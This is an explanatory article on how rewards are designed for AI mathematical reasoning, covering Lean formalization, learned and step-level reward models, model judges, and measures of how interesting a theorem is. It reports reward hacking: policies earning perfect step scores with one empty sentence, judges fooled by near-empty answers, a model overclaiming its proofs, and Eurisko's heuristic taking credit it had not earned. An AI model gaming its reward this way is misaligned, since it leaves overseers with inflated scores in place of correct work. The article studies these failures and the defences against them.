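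### A proof of the same theorem by another route

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. It said that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, at least if a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. The company published a paper and a Lean proof. Mathematicians still disagree about whether the result answers the original prize question, but de Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the Lean code passed checkers that community members built themselves.

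A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean proof doesn't follow the paper. They begin with a much simpler case. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative if x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but that didn't show that the original argument was valid.

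They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in Lean needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The two proofs sum different infinite series, and the Lean proof needs the extra derivative to make the terms of its series shrink faster. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code bound the effect of pressure with different inequalities and get different results.

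Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a reader who wants to learn the argument will read the paper, which Lean hasn't checked.

The model is given a formal statement and an informal proof as a guide, and it revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The mismatch arises because the model's reward or stopping point depends only on that acceptance, not on whether the code follows the informal proof. If the informal proof contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

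Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect translator for all mathematical texts, but people can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described the same discrepancies. A designer could add a reward for faithfulness by having a model make this comparison, but the reward would then depend partly on that model's opinion.

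OpenAI's larger release on October 6 raises the same issue on a greater scale. It contained 722 manuscripts written by AI, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument and a construction, and the other two depended on that construction. A faithful formalization would have exposed the error, because the kernel would have rejected the false step.

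According to OpenAI's repository in October, 300 of the remaining 719 main results (about 42 percent) had Lean proofs. For the other 419, readers had to trust the informal argument or check it themselves. Even a Lean proof of the main result doesn't guarantee that every lemma in the manuscript is correct. Buzzard has complained that AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

### Valid proofs with little value

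Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, points out that Lean also accepts "junk" theorems. For example, 1/0 = 0 is a theorem, because division needs a value in every case and Mathlib uses 0 for this one. A proof of it would earn a reward of 1, the same as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 or of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Fermat proof is valid and concerns one of the most famous theorems in mathematics, but Buzzard says it "adds nothing" to the mathematics. He had already put the chance that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9 percent. He was impressed instead that AI agents could formalize thousands of pages of research in 11 days, since mathematicians may soon be able to check new work as they write it. A reward for the individual proof would not measure this benefit of the method.

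A reward for validity also does nothing to make a proof short or reusable. Buzzard found that the Fermat code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Mathlib can't add the code at present because it doesn't accept AI reviews, and its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code. They already have more than 600 proposed additions in their active queue. A designer could penalize length, but Mathlib's reviewers also care whether a definition is general enough and whether other people can build on it.

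Designers can exclude worthless theorems by choosing which theorems the model should prove. The kernel then only has to check the proofs.

Proving the right theorem isn't enough for mathematicians who think the aim is understanding. James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, was "super excited" about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and said no human yet fully understands it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that in December the Clay Mathematics Institute still hadn't decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had written the rules before the age of AI.

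## The case for learning the measure from judges

A proof assistant gives two valid proofs of the same theorem the same reward, even if every mathematician who reads them prefers the first. They may struggle to define what makes it better, but they can still recognize that it is better. Supporters of learned rewards conclude that nobody has to write the measure down. A developer can collect experts' judgments, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward.

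A learned reward can in principle cover clarity, insight and anything else experts notice. It can also score proofs written in ordinary language, as almost all proofs are. But the reward model learns the judges' mistakes along with their taste. Mathematicians also often disagree about quality, so the developer has to decide whose judgments to collect.

### From comparisons to scores

Few people could give a proof 7.3 out of 10 and mean the same thing by it next week. Saying which of two proofs is better is easier, so developers often ask for comparisons. To turn the choices into scores, they usually use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

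$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a judge will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. If the judge chooses A, training widens the gap a little. If she chooses B, training narrows it, and the adjustment is about 2.7 times as strong because the model had given that choice a lower probability (0.73 against 0.27). If judges choose A three times out of four, the gap settles at about 1.10, where the formula gives 75 percent.

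The reward model is itself a language model, altered to output one number, so it can also score proofs that no judge has compared. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change neither the predictions nor GRPO's advantages.

The formula assumes that the items lie on a single scale, but the editor's three referees preferred A to C, C to B and B to A, each time by two votes to one. The scores that best fit these votes are equal, so the model would predict an even chance in every comparison. A system trained with these scores as its reward would learn nothing from them about these three manuscripts.

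In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called this kind of reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison 2024). He objected that it predicts what looks good to human raters, which is only a proxy for solving the problem. He added that developers can't run the training for long before the policy learns to game the reward. DeepSeek-R1's long training run, five months later, relied on answer checks, so it doesn't refute his complaint about reward models.

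More recent reward models still have this weakness. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of responses, one genuine and one altered to exploit a reward model. On average, the models preferred the genuine response in 68 to 84 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. On an attack called hedge stripping, one model preferred the genuine response only 21 percent of the time. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant, since the largest did worse than several smaller ones on most types of attack.

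Training the policy also forces the reward model to extrapolate. Pan and colleagues point out that the reward model learns from a finite set of responses, while the policy keeps changing and writes text that is less and less like them. The reward model's scores can then vary a lot with small changes in wording.

### Marks for each step

One score for a long solution doesn't show where it went wrong. A process reward model instead predicts whether each step is correct. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers (outcome feedback) with feedback on each step (process feedback) on grade-school problems. Final answers were wrong about equally often, 13.8 percent of the time with outcome feedback and 12.9 percent with process feedback. But among solutions with the right answer, 12.7 percent contained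 a reasoning error with outcome feedback, compared with 3.4 percent with process feedback.

They also found that a reward model trained only on final answers agreed more closely with the step labels than with the answers it had learned from. Using it in reinforcement learning cut the 12.7 percent to 5.5 percent. So on easy problems, this reward model provided much of the benefit of having people mark each step.

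*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to harder, competition-style problems. Human labelers marked each step of a model's solution as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake. They labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to produce the PRM800K dataset, whose labels DeepSeekMath later questioned. The team chose mainly solutions that its current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the reward model had to have scored at least one step wrongly in each. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions selected in this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly selected ones.

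The best reward model then chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and its choice had the right answer 78.2 percent of the time. It beat both a reward model trained on outcomes and a vote for the most common answer, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. But Lightman and colleagues never used these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Choosing from a fixed set is a less demanding test than reinforcement learning, in which the policy can search for anything the reward model scores highly.

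A ranking needs one score per solution, so someone also has to choose how to combine the steps. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities, which gives the chance that every step is right if the steps are independent. Other designers take the lowest score or the last one. The choice matters:

| Solution | Product | Lowest | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 10 steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
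| B: 9 steps at 0.99 and one in the middle at 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| C: 100 steps at 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Ranking by the product puts A first and penalizes C heavily for its length, although each of C's steps is safer than any of A's. Ranking by the lowest score puts C first. Ranking by the last score doesn't separate B from C, even though B contains a doubtful step.

Step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to do without human labelers. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes one such method, which it uses as a baseline. A model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and the share of these continuations that reach the right answer estimates the step's quality. The method needs a known final answer, so it can't label the steps of a proof, and it gives a wrong step a good label if the model usually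 recovers from it.

### What happened when policies trained on step scores

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on AIME problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With a reward model from the Skywork family, which uses the last step's score, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. With one from Alibaba's Qwen family, which uses the lowest step score, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

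In the Qwen case, the policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no wrong step, and even its lowest score is perfect.

The Skywork policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To see how much of its reward gain came from style, the researchers had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent. The other 57 percent remained after rewording, but it can't have reflected much real improvement either, given the policy's accuracy.

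The policy was small and could hardly ever solve the problems it was given, so real progress would have been slow under any reward. A stronger policy might have found correct solutions before it found the tricks. Still, the Qwen reward model failed almost at once in ordinary training, even though it had resisted a direct attack in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of words that would raise its scores. So a reward model can pass one kind of safety test and still be a bad reward.

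*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes the problem to process reward models being learned verifiers, which can be gamed on individual steps, a weakness that automatic checks had removed from final answers. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns against using a process reward model as the main reward. A more cautious design uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails, since a right-or-wrong reward then gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that this design avoided the gaming that appeared when step scores were the whole reward.

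### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training but returned to them in November 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to grade proofs written in ordinary language and another to write them, with the first supplying the reward.

The grader gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is generally sound but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap. The team collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had a model attempt them, and had mathematical experts mark a sample of the attempts. They then used reinforcement learning to train the grader to write a critique followed by a mark. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's mark and s′ was the grader's.

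This reward has a loophole, because a grader that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets full reward even if the errors it lists don't exist. To close it, experts also marked the critiques, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the errors in a critique are real and justify the mark. The grader's reward became its accuracy multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented error could reduce the reward to zero. The meta-verifier's average score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's marks stayed as accurate as before.

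The proof writer had a similar problem with honesty. When the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim success even where the grader easily found a flaw. So its reward also covers its self-assessment:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here s is the grader's mark for the proof, s′ is the mark the writer gives itself, and m is the score for the quality of its self-critique. (A response in the wrong format gets 0.) With m = 1, the rewards are:

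| Grader's mark | Writer's own mark | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The writer earns the most by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes, and it earns more by admitting the errors it can't fix than by hiding them. The weights make correct mathematics count for more than honest self-marking. If they were swapped, a hopeless attempt that the writer marked 0 would earn 0.76, while a correct proof that it marked 0.5 would earn only 0.62.

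The second term also gives GRPO a training signal on problems that are too hard for the model. Suppose the model fails all eight attempts but admits it in two. Those two get 0.24 and the rest get 0, so they receive the same advantage as two correct answers would. On such a problem, GRPO trains the model only to admit failure.

As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new labeled examples, and the team automated the labeling. The grader reviews each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks each complaint. If enough complaints hold up, the proof gets the lowest mark they support. If no review finds a real problem, it gets a 1. The team sends unclear cases to experts or drops them from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced the human labelers.

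For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times, and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 reviews. Experts marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth, which is gold-medal standard in both. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human scored 90. (A comparison in which the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own grader did the marking.)

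So a learned judge can support serious training on proofs, at least for contest problems, which are known to be solvable and have solutions that fit on a few pages.

### Lists of criteria

A rubric breaks the judgment into parts. Someone lists the criteria for a problem and gives each a number of points, and a judge decides which criteria a proof meets. If c_k is 1 when the proof meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the number of points for that criterion, the simplest reward is the sum of w_k c_k over all the criteria.

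In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way to write long proofs in ordinary language. They collected about 5,000 Olympiad-style problems, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point grading scheme for each. One scheme, for a problem about a sequence of numbers, gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for proving that the sequence is bounded and 2 for proving that it eventually repeats. During training, a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI used these schemes to grade the proofs.

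Suppose half the attempts in a GRPO group prove the inequality and boundedness but go no further, which earns 5 points. The other half prove the inequality, assume boundedness without proof and deduce that the sequence repeats, which earns 3. The first kind gets an advantage of +1 and the second −1. Swapping the last two weights makes boundedness worth 2 points and repetition 4. The scores become 3 and 5, the advantages switch, and the model learns to skip the hard proof of boundedness and go on to the easier deduction that the sequence repeats.

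A grading scheme can also contain rules that do more than add up points. This one gives no credit for certain unsupported claims and caps the total at 5 for a particular incomplete argument. An outcome reward can include such rules because they apply to one proof at a time.

The small model scored 40 percent on a benchmark of Olympiad-style proofs, far above other models of its size. When it could use up to two million tokens on a problem, it scored 57 percent, close to Gemini 3 Pro's score. Its training data included 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, so it also learned indirectly from DeepSeek's experts.

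Criteria can cover more than validity. In *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving* (2026), the model writes its main insights and a sketch before the proof, and the verifier scores whether the three fit together. This is closer to what Thurston and Tao want from a proof, though an insight that fits the proof may still be obvious to any reader.

Rubrics can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria are wrong, and Gupta and Joshi stress that a better judge fixes only the first problem. On one set of disputed criteria, 18 model judges ranged from 56 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing, to 85 percent. As for the criteria themselves, rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer produced a policy that scored 32.0 on a medical benchmark, against 35.9 with reference answers. (What a policy does to a rubric over a long training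 run is a further question.)

### How well model judges agree with people

Model judges can agree closely with people when the task is to compare a response with a known answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people judge 500 responses and measured how closely model judges agreed with them, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their own judge reached 0.90, which means it agreed with people on 95 percent of the responses if half of them were correct.

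Zhao and colleagues built that judge after an earlier experiment failed. A policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, typically an opening such as "Solution" with nothing after it, and a 72-billion-parameter judge kept accepting them even though it had been given the reference answer. They then tried ten near-empty responses on many judges, including a single colon and the words "Thought process:". Two large open models accepted "Thought process:" 60 to 90 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone in up to 35 percent of cases on one of the tests. The newest commercial models accepted near-empty responses much less often, but still accepted some.

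Larger judges were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones. Having the judge reason first, or taking a majority vote, didn't reliably help. The researchers got better results by cutting 20,000 solutions down to their first sentences, labeling these as wrong and adding them to the judge's training data. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten tricks, though other tricks may still fool them.

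Whole proofs are harder to grade than answers, and the evidence on grading them is thinner. Shao and colleagues say that models trained only on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. They report that their automated marks "aligned well with expert judgments" but don't give a rate of agreement. The contest results are more informative. The proofs for the 20 problems that experts considered fully solved had passed all 64 reviews, and on the other problems the model had usually identified the real gap itself. These results are encouraging, but 20 problems is a small sample.

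The choice of judge matters too. Qu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models of up to 120 billion parameters couldn't reliably apply their grading schemes, while OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as its much larger counterpart. A policy may also try to influence its judge. The grading prompt in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a reference solution and an instruction to ignore any request inside the proof, such as one to "assume missing details are standard".

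### Judges weaker than the policy

In QED-Nano, the judge was five times the size of the policy and had a grading scheme from a stronger model. Nobody will have such a judge for the best policy in the world. If that policy makes an error too subtle for its judge to catch, the judge will give the proof full marks, and training will make similar errors more likely.

The usual reply is that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. Lean's kernel is an extreme example. It is a small program that could never find a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it can check one. It can do this only because a formal proof leaves nothing out. A reader of an ordinary proof has to fill in what the author skipped, which can take as much skill as writing the proof.

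Shao and colleagues offer two further reasons for optimism. First, judging whether a complaint is justified is easier than finding the flaw, so a model can be a useful meta-verifier before it is a good grader. Second, a grader can review the same work many times. If each review has a 10 percent chance of noticing a flaw, 64 independent reviews will all miss it about 0.1 percent of the time.

But reviews by similar models aren't independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models, acting as judges, carried about as much information as two independent votes. If 64 reviews were worth only two independent ones, they would miss that flaw 81 percent of the time. Repeated reviews by one model may be even more alike, and no number of them will reveal an error that the model can't recognize.

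Another study in the same survey provides direct evidence that judges fall behind the models they grade. A judge without reference answers rejected 68 percent of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one. It also wrongly rejected 49 percent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter. Checking responses may still have been easier than producing them, but it got harder as the producer improved, and the judge didn't improve with it. DeepSeek retrained its grader on the writer's latest proofs for this reason.

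Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Research Agents* that AI research systems now produce claims more easily than anyone can verify them. Of 24 systems they examined, 83 percent came with published code, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. These systems mostly do computational experiments, which are hard to check partly because records are missing, whereas a written proof at least contains its own evidence.

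A weaker judge can also make the policy explain its proofs more fully, by refusing full marks to any proof it can't follow. DeepSeek's instructions give a proof with omitted details at most 0.5, and don't accept a citation of a published theorem unless the policy proves the theorem too. This works for Olympiad problems, but nearly every research paper cites theorems without proving them, so the rule would deny almost all of them full marks. A grader that allowed citations would have to know whether each theorem exists, is true and supports the step it is cited for.

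## The case for rewarding what is interesting

A grader can mark a proof only after somebody has chosen a theorem to prove. The training methods described so far don't teach a model to make that choice. Mathematicians have to choose for themselves, and Tao lists taste in choosing worthwhile goals among the qualities of good mathematics. Supporters of a reward for interest argue that there are endless true statements and most are dull, so the reward should teach a system that explores mathematics by itself to recognize which ones are worth finding.

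In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman show how quickly dull truths multiply. Joining every pair of ten true statements with "and" gives about 100 new true statements. Joining pairs of those gives about 10,000, a third round gives 100 million, and a fourth gives 10 million billion. A proof assistant would accept every one of them, so a system with a reward of 1 for each new theorem could keep earning reward this way forever.

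Rewarding an agent for each new place it reaches can teach it to solve a maze. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that this doesn't work in mathematics, where not everything new is interesting. They write that "it is not known what objective function to optimize". A successful proof provides a reward, but how to reward exploration or the invention of concepts is still an open research problem.

They suggest that a designer could get around this by drawing Diophantine equations (polynomial equations to solve in whole numbers) at random and rewarding a system for finding each equation's solutions or showing that it is intractable. A new concept would then be judged by whether it helps solve equations. But someone still has to decide that these equations are worth solving.

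### AM and Eurisko

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a program called AM that looked for new mathematical concepts. Its knowledge was a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb. According to *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, AM used some of them to find promising topics, experiments and definitions, and others to rate its discoveries for utility and "interestingness".

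AM stored each concept as a piece of code in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by changing the code. Lenat (1983) concluded in *EURISKO* that this worked because Lisp is closely related to mathematics. A small change to the code for a useful concept often produced another useful concept, so the interest rules had good candidates to choose from. AM eventually failed because it couldn't invent heuristics for the new fields it reached.

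Its successor, Eurisko, could write heuristics too. Each concept and heuristic had a number called its Worth, up to 1,000; set union had a Worth of 650. Eurisko could revise these numbers. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, the Worth of an energy gun fell from 500 to 100 while the program was designing fleets for a game. The program also recorded who had created each concept, which was always Lenat at first but later was often one of the heuristics.

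One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. The heuristic was getting credit for work it hadn't done, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture with high Worth. In the slightly different account on LessWrong's Eurisko page, the heuristic got this credit by listing itself as the creator of other useful heuristics, so the program used it more often.

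Lenat also saw a problem with always pursuing whatever currently scores highest. Research on a topic often seems to stall until a lucky discovery restarts it, so a program that leaves a topic as soon as its score falls will make only superficial discoveries. He therefore gave each topic its own list of tasks and had Eurisko stay with one topic for a while, sometimes for days of computing time.

Later programs used other hand-written scores. Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024) list eight of them in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*. "Obviousness" counts the steps in a theorem's derivation, "weight" counts its symbols, and "complexity" counts the different functions and relations in it. "Surprisingness" measures new relationships between concepts, and "usefulness" measures how much a theorem has contributed to proofs of other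 interesting theorems. Quaresma et al. describe the scores as speculative and propose surveying experts to validate them.

Quaresma and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every theorem-producing program, whether that program will find interesting theorems. They infer that the search for interesting theorems has to rely on heuristics. But their proof is about judging programs, so it doesn't rule out a reliable score for individual theorems.

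### Dull theorems with high scores

More recent measures have precise formulas, but a dull theorem can score well on each of them. Novelty is the simplest:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = 1 - \max_y \text{sim}(x, y)$$

Here y runs over earlier results, and sim is 1 when two statements are the same. Gangloff (2026) calculates novelty this way in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, using a language model to represent each statement as a list of numbers and comparing the lists. This method could give a high score to the theorem that there are 25 primes below 100 and that every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is bounded, because nobody has had a reason to write anything like it.

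Minimo, a system that Poesia and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for theorems that are difficult but still provable. It invents conjectures in subjects such as arithmetic and tries to prove them. The search also gives a probability for the proof it finds, and a low probability means that the proof was hard to find. If p is that probability, a simple score of this kind would be

$$\text{difficulty}(x) = -\log_2 p$$

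for a theorem that the system proves, and 0 for a conjecture that it can't. A proof with a probability of 1/2 scores 1, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 scores 10. Minimo uses its difficulty signal to train the part that makes conjectures, so the conjectures can get harder as the prover improves. This also suits GRPO, which needs a mix of successes and failures.

A measure of interest based on difficulty would rate the product of two 20-digit numbers as a very interesting theorem for a prover that is bad at arithmetic. Gangloff remarks that difficulty reflects the prover as much as the result. Still, difficulty carries some information about which theorems are interesting. Gangloff gave a 7-billion-parameter prover 32 attempts at each of about 8,500 theorems from Mathlib. It proved 8 percent of the theorems that mathematicians had singled out, 18 percent of similar theorems that they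 hadn't, and 38 percent of theorems chosen at random.

Another measure divides the length of the proof by the length of the statement. Barkeshli and colleagues define a theorem's efficiency as

$$E(P) = \frac{m(P)}{l(P)}$$

where l(P) is the length of the statement and m(P) is the total length of all the statements in its simplest proof. The idea is that a short theorem with a long proof saves a lot of work for anyone who can quote it. But a theorem that gives the millionth digit of π fits on one line, and its proof is a long calculation. Euclid's theorem on primes scores much lower because its proof is only a few lines long.

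Compression measures how much work a theorem actually saves. Gangloff uses a version of an idea from Bengio and Malkin (2024). If u proofs use a theorem, the library could repeat the theorem's proof u times or include it once along with the statement. The saving is

$$\text{gain}(x) = \max(u-1,\,0)\cdot|\text{proof}| - |\text{statement}|$$

A theorem with a 50-line proof and a 2-line statement, used in ten other proofs, saves 9 × 50 − 2 = 448 lines. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the longest proof in Mathlib in October 2025 was about 600 lines long, and that without definitions and lemmas that save lines in this way, it would have been more than a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) times as long.

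A routine rule for rearranging sums, such as a + (b + c) = b + (a + c), is a dull theorem. But if its proof takes 3 lines, its statement takes 1, and 10,000 other proofs use it, it saves 29,996 lines. By this count, Fermat's Last Theorem would score below zero if no other proof used it. Yet its ratio of proof length to statement length would be enormous, at least going by its 13-million-line proof. So two measures meant to capture the work a theorem saves can give opposite results for the same theorem.

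### Learning a measure in FERMAT

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, searched automatically for a measure of interestingness. In their environment, FERMAT, a program develops a theory one action at a time. It can make a definition, make a conjecture, or run an automatic prover to try to settle a conjecture. Suppose the program already has the relation y = x × z. One rule adds "there is a z such that", which defines "x divides y". Another rule then sets x to 2, which defines even numbers.

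The designers choose a set of well-known concepts, and the program gets a reward of 1 for finding one of them and 0 for anything else. Because these rewards are rare, the program needs some guidance between them. It gets this from an interest function I(m, S), which scores a definition or theorem m given the theory S so far. The best interest function is the one that leads to the most reward:

$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

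where R_t is the reward at step t when I guides the search, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. A language model writes candidate functions as short Python programs. FERMAT runs a search with each one, and the most successful candidates serve as examples for the next round. From time to time, a language model also picks out useful pieces of code to reuse.

In elementary number theory and finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements), the learned functions were significantly better than hand-written functions at finding known concepts. People can also read the learned functions, so they may be able to see what the program rewards.

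But the experiment measures rediscovery, so a new concept as good as the prime numbers would get a reward of 0 because it isn't in the set. The interest function can also score dull theorems highly. Suppose it gives points for anything involving divisibility, because divisibility often leads to primes. Then the theorem that every divisor of 6 also divides 12 would get a high score.

### What mathematicians single out

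Gangloff tested measures of interest against choices that mathematicians had already made. He used 237,115 hand-written theorems from Mathlib and three signs that people consider a theorem important:

- Marked: the documentation of a file includes the theorem among the main results. This applied to 3,205 theorems.
- Listed: the theorem is on one of four lists, which include a list of 100 famous theorems and an undergraduate curriculum.
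- Named: a comment gives the theorem a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". This applied to 1,684 theorems.

The labels overlap very little. For any two of them, only 3 to 10 percent of the theorems with at least one label have both.

He then described each theorem with 15 features that a program can compute once the theorem has a proof. They include the length of the statement, its hypotheses, its novelty, how improbable its wording is under a language model, and the ratio of proof length to statement length. Another feature, dependency height, is the length of the longest chain of earlier results the theorem depends on. Another measures how widely the proof draws on different areas of mathematics. Because proofs are longer in some areas than in others, he converted each measurement to a percentile within the theorem's own area. A theorem's score is a weighted sum of its features. He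 fitted the weights to each label and tested them on files not used for fitting.

To test a score, Gangloff used a statistic called AUROC. It is the probability that the score ranks a theorem with the label above one without it, when both come from the same area. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Score | Marked | Listed | Named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
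| Proof length over statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| All 15 features and the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features together predicted people's choices of theorems better than any one feature did, which is evidence against reducing interest to any single simple measure. Adding information about how the theorems were later used made almost no difference, so those choices were predictable before anyone had used the theorems.

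The judge was a 32-billion-parameter model from 2024 that read each statement and rated it from 0 to 9. When it could also read the proof, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems and better than them on the lists. Gangloff thinks the judge's ratings reflect which results people teach and survey, which no feature of the theorem can show. Combining the judge with the features worked better than using either alone. A newer model might be a better judge.

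The results for definitions were very different. The features reached only 0.609 and the judge 0.549, while later use reached 0.677. The value of a definition seems to lie in what it makes possible, so a system that invents one may not be able to score it until it has been used.

### One set of weights for three labels

Gangloff also asked whether the people behind these labels value the same things. He fitted one shared set of weights to all three labels, along with a small adjustment for each, and measured how much of the signal remains without the adjustment:

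$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AUROC with shared weights} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC with own weights} - 0.5}$$

For marked theorems, the shared weights score 0.758 and the label's own weights score 0.783. Guessing would score 0.5, so the shared weights keep 91 percent of the improvement over guessing (0.258 of 0.283). They keep 99 percent for listed theorems and 98 percent for named ones. The shared weights give higher scores to novel theorems, theorems with proofs that are long relative to their statements, and theorems that rest on deep chains of results from several areas.

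These figures probably overstate the agreement, because the shared weights had already been trained on the label Gangloff tested them on. When he trained weights on one label and tested them on another, they kept between 73 and 95 percent of the signal by the same formula, which is still a lot of agreement for labels that mostly apply to different theorems.

It is also more agreement than Inglis and Aberdein found when mathematicians assessed a single proof. The two results are compatible because Gangloff's labels record the choices of whole communities over thousands of theorems, where individual differences may cancel out. He did find individual differences among 500 authors of research papers, based on the results they chose to state in their introductions. Each author's preferences were fairly stable from one half of their papers to the other, but the differences between authors were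 small compared with what they had in common. Surprisingly, the features could not detect differences in preference between areas of mathematics.

The shared weights also worked in parts of two other formal libraries. In Metamath's library, they predicted a list of 100 famous theorems almost as well as weights fitted to that library (0.769 against 0.778). But they tended to rank named results such as the commutative law below ordinary ones (AUROC 0.416). Such laws are important but elementary, and the weights favor theorems that build on many earlier results.

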